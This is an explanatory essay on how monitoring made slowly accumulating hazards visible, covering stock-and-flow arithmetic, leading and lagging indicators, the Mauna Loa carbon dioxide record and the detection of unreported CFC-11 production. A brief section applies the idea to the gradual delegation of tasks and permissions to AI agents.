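# Monitoring systems that made slowly accumulating hazards visible, and what a comparable measure of AI would need

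## Hazards that build up slowly and the kinds of indicator that track them

An accumulating hazard grows through many small additions, none of them alarming alone. Examples include the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air, the spread of bacteria that resist antibiotics, and the growth of risky loans across a banking system. People rarely experience this growth as an event, and the public tends to debate it only after someone creates a way to measure the total, such as a gas analyser on a mountain, a network of laboratories that pool their test results, or a form that every bank must file each quarter.

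Political scientists use a related term, the creeping crisis. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, gives advance signs, and gets uneven attention and too little action from the authorities. In their account, the threat and the attention people pay to it need not rise and fall together. One of their examples is the overuse of antibiotics, which has gone on for many years while people notice scattered problems, such as a resistant infection in one hospital or another.

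### Why small additions escape notice

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn named part of the answer "the tyranny of small decisions". In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he supposes that a hundred consumers each choose some option x. Together, their choices cause the market to make a large decision X, equal to 100x. The same hundred people might well have voted against X if asked, but nobody asked them.

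Kahn's example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. As Odum (1982) retells it in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, most residents would have liked to keep the train, but they ended it through their separate choices to go by car, plane or bus. Odum, an ecologist, applied the idea to land. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 without anyone planning it, because owners converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, also added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked, but his two-page paper cites no survey, so this is a guess. His argument doesn't depend on that guess, because no one ever asked the public whether to keep them.

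Timing also helps these hazards build up. Someone who drains a tract of land, or prescribes an antibiotic just in case, benefits at once, while the harm comes years later and often to somebody else. A government considering whether to step in faces the reverse order, with the costs before the benefits. In slides for a call on late responses to environmental hazards, CHE (2013), an environmental health network, wrote that the costs of acting come soon, fall on particular parties and are easy to calculate (and to exaggerate), whereas the benefits often come late, are widely spread and are hard to calculate.

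The harm can also move elsewhere. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter from the European Environment Agency's 2001 study of hazards such as asbestos and sulphur dioxide, describes how European countries responded to the respiratory illness of the 1950s with taller smokestacks and smokeless fuel. This worked locally, but the acid gases then travelled further before they came down, and Sweden seemed to suffer the most. The agency suspects that this success drew attention away from the chimneys' total emissions. Boin and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which authorities deal well with a symptom, attention lapses, and the underlying threat can regain momentum.

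People may underrate a gradual trend even when they can see the data. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) compared reactions to continuous records (mean temperature) and binary ones (whether a lake froze each winter). The records reflected equivalent trends, but participants who saw the binary version judged the impact of climate change to be greater. The proposed explanation is that binary data create an illusion of a sudden shift. The experiments measured judgements, so they leave open whether people would act differently.

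Slow hazards can go unaddressed even when people know about them. The European Environment Agency found that in many of its cases, adequate information existed years or decades before regulators took decisive action, and in some cases more than a century before. The agency mostly picked hazards that turned out to be real, so its cases cannot show how often an early warning is a false alarm. Often, nobody had the job of collecting the information. No one collated the data on benzene, and no one systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers, despite clear warnings between 1898 and the 1920s and techniques that would have made monitoring possible at the time. The agency suggests that people presumably assumed evidence of harm would emerge by itself, and in good time.

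### Stock and flow

A stock is the amount of something present at a given moment, and a flow is the rate at which it enters or leaves. The amount of water in a bathtub is a stock, and the rates at which water enters from the tap and leaves through the drain are flows.

If 4 units of a pollutant flow into a stock of 100 units each year, and natural processes remove 2% of the stock each year, the stock grows by 2 units in the first year, to 102. In the second year removal rises to 2.04 units, so the stock grows by 1.96. Removal keeps rising with the stock, which approaches 200 units, the level at which removal would equal the inflow. The stock therefore nearly doubles over time even though the inflow stays constant. After *t* years it is 200 − 100 × 0.98^*t*, and the remaining distance to 200 halves about every 34 years.

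If the inflow is instead halved on the first day, from 4 units to 2, it equals removal and the stock stays at 100. A 50% cut, which would be drastic in almost any industry, stops the stock from rising but does not reduce it.

| Inflow | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 35 | Year 100 | Level it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a year | 100 | 118 | 151 | 187 | 200 |
| 3 a year | 100 | 109 | 125 | 143 | 150 |
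| 2 a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 a year for 35 years, then 2 | 100 | 118 | 151 | 114 | 100 |

With an inflow of 3, a regulator could truthfully report a cut of a quarter while the stock kept climbing towards 150. If the halving comes in year 35 instead of year 0, the stock starts to fall then, but takes roughly another 34 years to lose half of the excess. With no cut, the yearly gain is largest at the beginning, at 2 units, and has dropped below 1 by year 36. Anyone who judged this hazard by its latest annual change would therefore see an improvement every year, even though the stock was still growing.

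The constant 2% removal rate is a simplification. Real rates change, and for some hazards they are close to zero, so any inflow raises the stock for good.

This takes only arithmetic, but people get it wrong. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on greenhouse gases, which were then being emitted about twice as fast as they were removed (the same ratio as 4 to 2 above). Most of the students believed that the concentration in the atmosphere could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to believing that a bathtub filling faster than it drains will never overflow. They suggest that such mistakes may explain low public support for climate policy better than indifference to the future does. The experiments tested what students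 understood, not how anyone votes, so this suggestion goes some way beyond the evidence. It is better established that waiting for proof of harm is a reasonable policy when the harm will stop soon after the inflow does, but a poor one when a large stock has to drain first.

### Input and outcome indicators

An input indicator measures what feeds the hazard, such as emissions or sales of antibiotics. Safety specialists call it a leading indicator because it changes before the harm does. An outcome indicator measures the harm or a direct sign of it, such as resistant infections or bank failures, and is called a lagging indicator because it changes late. A measured stock, such as the concentration of a gas in the air, changes after the emissions but before the damage.

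Much of the practical thinking about leading and lagging indicators comes from chemical plants. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes leading indicators as routine checks that people are carrying out key actions as intended, and lagging indicators as signs that a desired safety outcome has failed. These leading indicators track inputs to safety, such as inspections, so a falling number is the bad sign, whereas with emissions it is a rising one. According to the guide, too many firms rely on failure data and so change things only after something has gone wrong. It adds that chance alone often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic, which means that a clean record may be luck. It recommends pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one for every critical control.

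Input and outcome indicators are paired because each makes up for the other's weakness. An input indicator gives people time to act, but only if the theory linking the input to the harm is right. Neil Budworth, writing in the trade press for safety managers, mentions a study of South African mines that scored well on safety audits but had poor accident records. He reports the study second-hand, but it illustrates the risk that managers will rely on a leading indicator that doesn't predict accidents. An outcome indicator needs much less theory, since few people will dispute that a dead patient or a failed bank is a bad sign, but it comes only after harm has been done.

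The labels "leading" and "lagging" can mislead, because the same indicator can be either, depending on the harm in question. BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005, is an example. The Baker panel, which examined safety at BP's refineries afterwards, criticised the company for relying on lagging, after-the-fact indicators. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) agreed that BP had watched figures such as injuries that kept employees off work, but denied that their lateness was the problem. Such figures mostly reflect falls, strains and other everyday accidents, and carry little information about whether a vessel or pipe is about to fail. A more relevant count, of incidents in which the refinery lost containment of a substance, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to HPOG's *Performance indicators*, a briefing note for the oil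 and gas industry. Each leak was a failure that had already happened, so the count was lagging with respect to the controls that should have prevented leaks, but it was leading with respect to the explosion, by up to three years.

### Baseline, coverage, proxy and gaming

A **baseline** is the level against which people judge a change. It can drift. In fisheries, for example, each generation of biologists tends to treat the fish stocks it first saw as normal, and so overlooks earlier changes.

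**Coverage** is the share of the relevant population, firms or activity that the data include. The European Environment Agency recounts that during the epidemic of BSE ("mad cow disease"), the British government cited a lack of evidence of danger, while nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain. Because coverage was zero, the lack of evidence meant very little.

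A **proxy** is a measure used in place of something harder to observe, as BP's injury figures were used for the condition of its plant. It is useful only as long as the two stay correlated.

**Gaming** means changing what one reports, or when, to improve the indicator without reducing the hazard. It does not include honest errors in the data. For example, a bank is gaming if it shrinks its balance sheet for the reporting date and expands it again the next morning.

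### Why the question arises for AI

Organisations hand work to AI systems in small, similar steps. A company might let a model draft replies to customers, later let it send the routine ones, and later still let it issue small refunds, until the supervisor stops reading the log. Each step saves time straight away and is small enough for a team leader to approve, if anyone approves it at all, and no single step is a decision to depend on AI. Permissions build up this way especially for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code or making payments. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person approving each step, depends on how it is configured and not on which tools it has. Depending on its permission settings, a coding agent can work through many steps from a single prompt. The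 stock here is the set of tasks and permissions that AI systems hold today, and the flow is what people hand over in a month less what they take back. It is still unclear how dangerous that stock is. Stein judged that the structural risks of large-scale deployment, such as financial agents setting off a bank run by withdrawing money at the same time, were still mostly theoretical. Starting a count now would at least give later observers a baseline.

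### Four questions for any monitoring system

The European Environment Agency asked the experts who wrote its case studies four questions: when the first credible warning came, what regulators did or failed to do, what the resulting costs and benefits were, and what future decision-makers could learn. The experts found the question about costs and benefits the hardest. These questions suit the history of a hazard, but a slightly different set works better for the history of an instrument.

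- **What did it measure?** An input, a stock, an outcome, or a proxy for one of them, and against which baseline.
- **Who supplied the data?** A scientist who samples the open air needs nobody's cooperation. A regulator who counts loans or prescriptions depends on the people whose conduct is at issue, and it matters a great deal whether they may refuse.
- **How could it mislead?** Gaps in coverage and gaming are the obvious ways, but analysts can also mislead themselves. A satellite programme dedicated to monitoring ozone detected major depletion before the announcement of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the results looked so suspect that the analysts set them aside.
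- **What action followed?** The agency names asbestos, PCBs (a family of persistent industrial chemicals), pollution of the Great Lakes and acid rain as cases in which decision-makers effectively ignored warnings, including some that were late and loud, because of short-term economic and political interests.

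## The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa

The longest record of direct measurements of carbon dioxide in the air comes from an observatory 3,400 metres up Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, started the record in March 1958. Its graph, known as the Keeling curve, is a rising line with a yearly ripple. It tracks the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, measured as the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air, or parts per million (ppm). Before the Industrial Revolution the level was about 280 ppm or less. In April 2026 it averaged about 431 ppm, a record high, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm as Mauna Loa Observatory faces funding cuts*.

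### Why earlier measurements had settled nothing

Scientists had speculated since the late nineteenth century that carbon dioxide from burning coal might build up in the air and warm it, but they had no solid evidence of a rise. Charles Keeling recalls in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that published values ran from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator, and that most researchers believed the concentration varied from place to place with no clear trend. In the mid-1950s a new Scandinavian network took special care to sample in open country, but its results varied just as widely.

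Inaccurate methods made carbon dioxide levels appear to vary by 150 ppm from place to place. Most planners of the International Geophysical Year, the worldwide research campaign of 1957–58, therefore thought that finding a global trend would take a large network of stations, and that crude chemical analysis would do, since an error of a few ppm would hardly matter. This reasoning was circular, because it justified the inaccurate methods by the variation they had produced. More stations using the same methods would mostly have produced more scatter.

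The old data also misled people about how much carbon dioxide the oceans were removing from the air. They suggested a rise about as large as if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed there. In 1957, however, Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, and the chemist Hans Suess predicted that the oceans would absorb much of it.

Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air more or less by accident. As a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, he was studying carbon in river water, which also required measurements of the air. He used a slower and much more accurate method than the Scandinavians, and near midday on sunny days he kept getting about 315 ppm in forests, on beaches, on mountains and over the ocean. In June 1955 his lowest reading in a Yosemite forest was 316.2 ppm, and over barren ground a few miles away he found 315.9. He concluded that the air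 had a characteristic background level, at least along the coast where he had sampled. If the same was true more widely, one accurate instrument in the right place could reveal more than a network of inaccurate ones.

Harry Wexler, head of research at the US Weather Bureau, listened to Keeling for 15 minutes early in 1956 and decided to press for continuous measurements at Mauna Loa. The decision was a gamble, because Keeling wanted to use an industrial analyser that he had never tested, and its manufacturer didn't claim it was accurate enough. The gases needed to calibrate it did not yet exist.

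### How the measurement works

The analyser shines infrared light through a stream of air. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that light, while nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, absorb almost none, so the dimming depends on how much carbon dioxide is present. The reading is continuous but only relative, so an operator has to feed in gases of known concentration and see where the air falls between them. If a reference gas at 310 ppm gives a reading of 40 and one at 320 ppm gives 60, air that gives 52 is at 316 ppm.

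The known concentrations of the reference gases come from a manometer, an instrument that measures gas pressure. The chemist freezes the carbon dioxide out of a measured quantity of air with liquid nitrogen, removes the remaining gas, and lets the carbon dioxide warm up in a small chamber of known volume. The chemist then calculates the number of carbon dioxide molecules from the pressure, volume and temperature, and divides it by the number of molecules in the original air to get the concentration. Five litres of air at 315 ppm contain only about 1.6 millilitres of carbon dioxide. Measuring one sample took over an hour, so Keeling used the manometer to check the reference gases and the analyser for monitoring.

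A tank of reference gas runs out, and its carbon dioxide concentration can drift. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009), co-written by Charles Keeling's son Ralph, describes how Charles dealt with this. Staff compared each working tank 20 to 30 times with a longer-lasting tank at the observatory. They compared the longer-lasting tanks at least 50 times with tanks kept at Scripps, both before and after use in the field. They also compared some of the Scripps tanks at least 150 times with gases that Charles had measured on the manometer. Between 1959 and 1974 the Scripps tanks drifted by 0.06 ppm.

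Despite this care, the record contained a much larger error. Keeling had made his reference gases from carbon dioxide and pure nitrogen, because oxygen might have degraded them. In the early 1970s, a comparison of several kinds of analyser gave conflicting results because the oxygen in real air slightly changes how the instruments respond. Correcting for this raised the whole record by 2.5 to 4 ppm. The concentration was then rising by about 1 ppm a year, so the error equalled roughly three years of growth. It did little damage because it was similar in every year, and most uses of the data depended on differences between years. But if Scripps had switched to reference gases made with air without comparing them with the old ones, the graph would have shown a false jump of several ppm. To prevent this, the laboratory kept its nitrogen mixtures alongside the new ones.

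The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the Mauna Loa observatory. Tans and Thoning, who work for the agency, write in *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (2008) that the observatory's altitude makes it well placed to measure air representative of very large areas. The volcano and nearby plants can still affect the readings. The crater is about 6 kilometres away, and in light winds its gases can reach the intake. According to NASA, such readings jump so sharply that staff notice them at once. Plants on the lower slopes have a subtler effect. Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate research, explains that after sunrise the warming ground draws air uphill, and this air has lost carbon dioxide to photosynthesis. At night the flow reverses and brings clean air down from above.

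According to its *How are CO2 Data Processed?*, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography therefore keeps only runs of at least five consecutive hours in which the readings within each hour vary by less than 0.15 ppm (one standard deviation) and the hourly averages agree to within 0.22 ppm. It also drops afternoon periods that meet these criteria but are notably lower than other recent stable periods.

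It is hard to call the main rule cherry-picking, because it selects steady readings whether they are high or low. The afternoon rule does remove low values, so it must raise the average slightly, but because it is applied the same way every year, it cannot produce the upward trend. NOAA has also run its own measurements at the site since May 1974, with a different calibration and different selection rules, and Skeptical Science puts the average disagreement between the two programmes at 0.04 ppm.

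### The first results

Revelle wanted Keeling to set up sampling from ships and aircraft before going to Mauna Loa, and refused to sign his travel orders. Wexler eventually sent a meteorologist, Ben Harlin, to install the analyser instead. Harlin and the observatory's director, Jack Pales, got it running in March 1958. On the first day it measured about 313 ppm on the scale of the time (just under 316 after the later correction), within 1 ppm of the value Keeling had told Harlin to expect.

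Keeling called that agreement an accident. The concentration rose in April and again in May. Power failures then stopped the equipment for several weeks, and when it restarted in July the concentration had fallen below March's level. After it fell again in August, Keeling feared that the readings would prove hopelessly erratic, like the older data. But the concentration climbed steadily from November, and in the second year the pattern repeated almost exactly, with a peak in May. The pattern came from plants in the Northern Hemisphere, which take in carbon dioxide as they grow each summer and release it over the winter.

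This regularity made the trend visible so early. The seasonal swing is about 6 ppm, and the yearly rise was then under 1 ppm, so an irregular swing of that size would have hidden the rise for years. Because the seasonal swing repeated so closely, Keeling could compare each month with the same month a year earlier and roughly estimate the rise after only two years. Revelle and others had hoped only for a reliable baseline to compare with measurements taken 10 or 20 years later. Samples from the South Pole were also higher in 1959 than in 1958, so the rise was not limited to Hawaii.

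Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) quotes Ralph Keeling comparing carbon dioxide measurements with surveys of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation, which oceanographers carry out only occasionally. He wrote that if carbon dioxide had been measured that infrequently, it would have taken decades to get convincing evidence that it was rising.

### From parts per million to tonnes

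The concentration can be converted into a weight. Dry air around the Earth weighs about 5.13 million billion tonnes. One millionth of that, multiplied by the weight of a carbon atom relative to an average molecule of air (12.01 ÷ 28.97), is about 2.13 billion tonnes, so each ppm of carbon dioxide contains 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon. The share of emissions that stays in the air, called the airborne fraction, is then

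airborne fraction = (rise in ppm × 2.13) ÷ (emissions in billion tonnes of carbon)

In 2025 people released a little over 10 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and cement, and roughly another billion by clearing forests and other changes in land use. If all of it had stayed in the air, the concentration of carbon dioxide would have risen by more than 5 ppm. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives 427.87 ppm for July 2025 and 429.12 ppm for July 2026, a rise of 1.25 ppm, or 2.7 billion tonnes of carbon. Judging by those two months alone, about a quarter of the carbon released stayed in the air.

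That quarter is a poor estimate because the amount that land and sea absorb varies a great deal from year to year, partly with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, expects El Niño to push the rise towards record levels. A longer period gives a steadier estimate. The World Meteorological Organization's global average rose from 377.5 ppm in 2004 to 426.8 ppm in 2025, as Common Dreams reported in *'Another Year, Another New Record'* (2026). That increase of 49.3 ppm in 21 years is equivalent to about 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Emissions from fossil fuels and cement averaged roughly 9.5 billion tonnes a year over the period, so about 53% of that amount stayed in the atmosphere. Including emissions from land-use change, the share is a little under half.

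Charles Keeling had reached nearly the same figure by early 1962, after four years of data, which settled the argument about the oceans in favour of Revelle and Suess. Ralph Keeling later measured oxygen in the air, which helped to show where the other half goes. Plants release oxygen when they take in carbon dioxide, but seawater does not when it dissolves the gas, so oxygen measurements help to distinguish the two. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, a reprint of a 2013 *Nature* article, puts the shares at roughly a quarter of emissions for the oceans and a quarter for plants.

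Halving emissions would nearly stop the rise in carbon dioxide, not just halve it, at least for a while, because removal depends mainly on the excess already in the air. The same thing happened in the earlier example when inflow was cut from 4 units to 2. The share of emissions that stays in the air has been near half for sixty years because emissions kept growing and removal grew along with the stock, but it would not stay there if emissions fell.

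Year-to-year variation also limits how well the curve can check the emissions countries report. If a large country left half a billion tonnes of carbon out of its accounts one year, the omitted emissions would add about a tenth of a ppm at Mauna Loa, far too little to distinguish from the effect of an El Niño. Air measurements are a much more sensitive check on industrial gases with no large natural sources, and measurements of one such gas, CFC-11, revealed unreported production.

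### Paying for the record

Keeling could sample the open air without anyone's permission, but he depended on others for funding. According to Sundquist and Keeling, the "penalties" in the title of his memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (Keeling, 1998), were his dealings with federal programme managers who wanted to cut his funding, take over his measurements, or both.

Money first ran short in 1963, when budget cuts at the Weather Bureau threatened several projects on the mountain. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reports that Keeling saved his project by appealing to the National Science Foundation. But the measurements still stopped for a time in 1964, and they would probably have ended for good if he had not pushed hard to restart them.

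The success of the record led to the next threat to Keeling's programme. In 1965 a panel of scientific advisers to President Johnson, with Keeling among its members, recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators", meaning Keeling's group, continue precise measurements for at least several decades. Within weeks a Weather Bureau manager, Lester Machta, invited a Swedish specialist to help start an enhanced monitoring programme. His letter cited the recommendation but left out the collaborators. Machta later told Keeling that he hoped to relieve "creative scientists such as yourself" of tracking the long-term trend.

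Machta asked what would happen to the supply of reference gases if Keeling lost interest or could not carry on. His worry was reasonable, because a record meant to last for decades seems unsafe when it depends on one man. But the agencies he had in mind had not yet shown that they could do the work. He also assumed that monitoring was routine, and the history of the measurements suggests otherwise. People found the oxygen error because they investigated why good instruments disagreed. Keeling's comparison of flasks with a continuous analyser revealed a smaller error, caused by grease on the stopcocks of flasks left in the Antarctic sun. Someone employed only to record readings would have had little reason to look for either error.

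Through the 1970s and 1980s, managers at the National Science Foundation and NOAA kept trying to move the whole programme to NOAA. The Department of Energy provided money, but at one point required two new discoveries a year. Keeling kept his measurements going mainly with two- or three-year grants from the National Science Foundation, each of which had to pass outside review. He argued that the record was important enough to justify two parallel sets of measurements at one site, and Mauna Loa ended up with two.

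Funding was also a problem for Keeling's son, Ralph. Until about 2010 he had around $700,000 a year for the carbon dioxide work. Then the National Science Foundation stopped its share, and he cut staff and ran the programme on about half as much. In 2013 Scripps appealed to the public on Twitter and got only a few small donations. NOAA's monitoring division was shrinking too, and its director told *Nature* that the agency could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because the two networks were valuable for being independent of each other. Earth Networks, a company that had planned 100 greenhouse gas stations, was running 25 and had no significant customers. Ralph Keeling thought a private donor would probably want to see stable government support before committing. The Scripps measurements at Mauna Loa are now mainly funded by a philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, with some help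 from Earth Networks, according to Monroe on the record's website, *The Keeling Curve*.

The two programmes use separate instruments and calibrations, but they are not fully independent because they share a building, a road and a power line. When Mauna Loa erupted in late November 2022, lava cut the road and the power, and both sets of measurements stopped. Scientists set up temporary equipment on Maunakea, a volcano about 34 kilometres to the north, and NOAA's series uses readings from there until July 2023.

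Scripps also relies on NOAA to run the observatory, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) points out, so a cut to one agency can stop both programmes. In March 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team recommended cancelling the lease on the NOAA office in Hilo that looks after the measurements. In a report carried by SpaceDaily, Ralph Keeling described the data as "very rock solid" and the programme behind it as fragile. The administration then proposed a budget that would have closed the observatory, though by August 2025 Congress had left NOAA's funding largely intact, Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported. The proposal for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026, again cuts money for Mauna Loa. The journalist Andrew Revkin wrote in May 2026 that Congress had blunted the administration's cuts to this kind of science, but he was speaking generally, so we can't tell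 from his remark what the observatory will get this time.

Hostility to climate science explains only part of this. Revkin recalls a 2017 interview with the physicist William Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good but would still maintain every existing measuring system. His explanation was that members of Congress look at a long record and ask whether the scientists are done yet.

### Did the curve lead to action?

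People often credit the Keeling curve with starting climate policy. The dates support a weaker claim. The figures below are rounded annual values.

| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa (ppm) | Fossil fuel and cement emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 320 | 3.1 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 337 | 5.4 |
| 1992 | Countries sign the UN climate convention | 357 | 6.2 |
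| 2005 | Kyoto Protocol takes effect | 380 | 8.1 |
| 2015 | Countries adopt the Paris Agreement | 401 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | Latest full year | 427 | 10.4 |

The 1965 report used Keeling's finding that about half of emissions stayed in the air to project future levels. As a remedy, it raised the idea of scattering reflective particles over the ocean so that the Earth would absorb less sunlight. It did not propose burning less fossil fuel. Governments did provide research, and Sundquist and Keeling credit the record with a key role in launching international programmes by the early 1970s.

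Some of the delay was reasonable, because the curve proved that the gas was accumulating but could not show how much warming or harm would follow. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Countries signed the first climate treaty in 1992, 13 years after that estimate and 27 years after the report to Johnson. The range of estimates had barely narrowed by then, so better science does not explain the timing very well. But in the meantime the United States had had a very hot summer in 1988, the climate scientist James Hansen had told the Senate that warming had begun, and governments had set up a joint panel to assess the evidence.

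The record probably did more to shape the treaty's terms than its timing. The convention's stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, which is a target for the amount accumulated in the atmosphere. Governments could probably not have agreed on such a target without a measurement they all trusted. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did, for developed countries only, starting in 2008, and the United States never ratified it. Nearly half of the excess carbon dioxide over the pre-industrial level has built up since countries signed the convention.

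Emissions grew by about 7% between 2015 and 2025, compared with about 20% in the decade before. Climate policy, cheaper solar panels and the end of China's construction boom may all have contributed to the slowdown. The carbon dioxide concentration still rose more in the later decade, by 26 ppm compared with 21 ppm.

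## CFC-11: air measurements that exposed unreported production

The air that NOAA samples at Mauna Loa also contains CFC-11, an industrial gas that manufacturers once used widely in insulating foam and chillers. CFC-11 slowly rises into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11 and its chemical relatives by 2010. A few years after the deadline, air measurements gave strong evidence that CFC-11 was still being produced.

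### What countries reported

Each country must report its production to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, including gas that factories use up making other chemicals or produce by accident. Reported world production fell from 99,800 tonnes in 1994 to 31,800 in 2002 and 400 in 2010, and was practically zero by 2013 (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*).

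These reports are an input indicator, and they come from the governments whose compliance is in question. The reports can also be wrong without any official lying, because a government can only report the production it knows about.

Even if reports of zero production had been correct, CFC-11 emissions would have continued. In 2008 about 1.42 million tonnes remained in old products, mostly foam, and roughly 50,000 tonnes a year were leaking out of this reserve, which specialists call the bank. The leaks didn't break any rules, so neither CFC-11 in the air nor continuing emissions proved a violation. Emissions that rose when they should have been falling would be the sign of one.

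### Working out emissions from the air

CFC-11 has no natural source, and sunlight destroys it at a roughly known rate. A NOAA chemist, Stephen Montzka, told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of it from the air each year. His team's calculations used an average lifetime of 57.5 years, which means a removal of 1 ÷ 57.5, or 1.74%, a year. If all emissions stopped, the amount in the air would fall at that rate. If it falls more slowly, new gas must be making up the difference:

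emissions = natural removal − observed fall

One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 in the air weighs about 24,300 tonnes, by the same conversion as for carbon dioxide. The table applies the formula to two periods. The observed rate for the later period comes from a follow-up study, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021).

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
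|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air (tonnes) | 6.0 million | 5.6 million |
| Natural removal in a year (tonnes) | 104,000 | 97,000 |
| Observed fall in a year | 0.85%, or 51,000 tonnes | 0.5%, or 28,000 tonnes |
| Emissions that fill the gap (tonnes) | 53,000 | 69,000 |

If emissions had stayed at 53,000 tonnes, the amount in the air would have fallen by about 0.8% a year in the later period. It fell by only 0.5%, and about 16,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year would explain the difference.

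This calculation treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues used a model with separate boxes for the two hemispheres and the stratosphere, and estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%.

The lifetime is the least certain number in the calculation. The best estimate at the time was 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years in the table raises both emission figures by about 11,000 tonnes but hardly changes the increase between the two periods. Similarly, the oxygen error in Keeling's reference gases hardly affected the trend.

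An extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 adds about 0.5 parts per trillion (ppt) to its concentration in the air, which is about 230 ppt. The team could detect this difference because the uncertainty in their global yearly average was 0.1 to 0.2 ppt.

### Ruling out other explanations

A slower fall could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, or that air was moving differently between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. To test this, the team compared CFC-11 levels in the two hemispheres. Most emissions come from the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more of the gas. After 2012 this difference grew by 50%. Slower mixing could explain the growth only if the mixing time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, and other industrial gases showed no such change.

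The team also ran three-dimensional models of the atmosphere using observed winds. With emissions held constant after 2012, simulated CFC-11 concentrations fell faster than measured concentrations, and the difference between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres did not grow. But the winds explained part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline, and the team warned that emissions might have risen by as little as half their estimate.

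The team concluded that new, unreported production was the most likely cause of the rise in emissions. They also considered whether old foam was leaking faster, for example because people were demolishing the buildings that contained it. That should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. If the production reports were accurate, the share of CFC-11 escaping each year from foam and other existing products would also have had to double in about 15 years, which the team thought improbable.

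An older puzzle shows why they needed so much evidence. As reported production dwindled after 2002, forecasters expected the yearly fall in CFC-11 concentrations to become 1.5 to 2 times as fast, but it did not. After correcting for a disturbance in the stratosphere between 2000 and 2006, Montzka and colleagues later found that emissions had declined by about 2% a year from 2002 to 2012. That is much closer to what a leaking bank would produce, so the slower-than-expected fall need not mean there was an earlier violation.

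### Locating the emissions

The first clue to the location came from Mauna Loa. In autumn, some of the air that reaches the observatory has passed over eastern Asia and carries HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. The two gases had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. This suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia, but the amount could not be estimated reliably. If all of it came from China, the country's annual emissions had grown by 10,000 to 35,000 tonnes, and the team did not claim to have identified the source.

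Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The instruments take frequent readings, which stay near a clean background level and jump when polluted air arrives. A wind model traces each parcel of air back over the land it crossed in the preceding days. If readings jump after air has crossed one province but not after it has crossed another, the first is the more likely source. The researchers then calculate which map of emissions best reproduces all the readings.

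Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise in CFC-11 emissions, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the source of the rest, which could be in other parts of China or elsewhere. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) attributes this uncertainty to gaps in the world's observations.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

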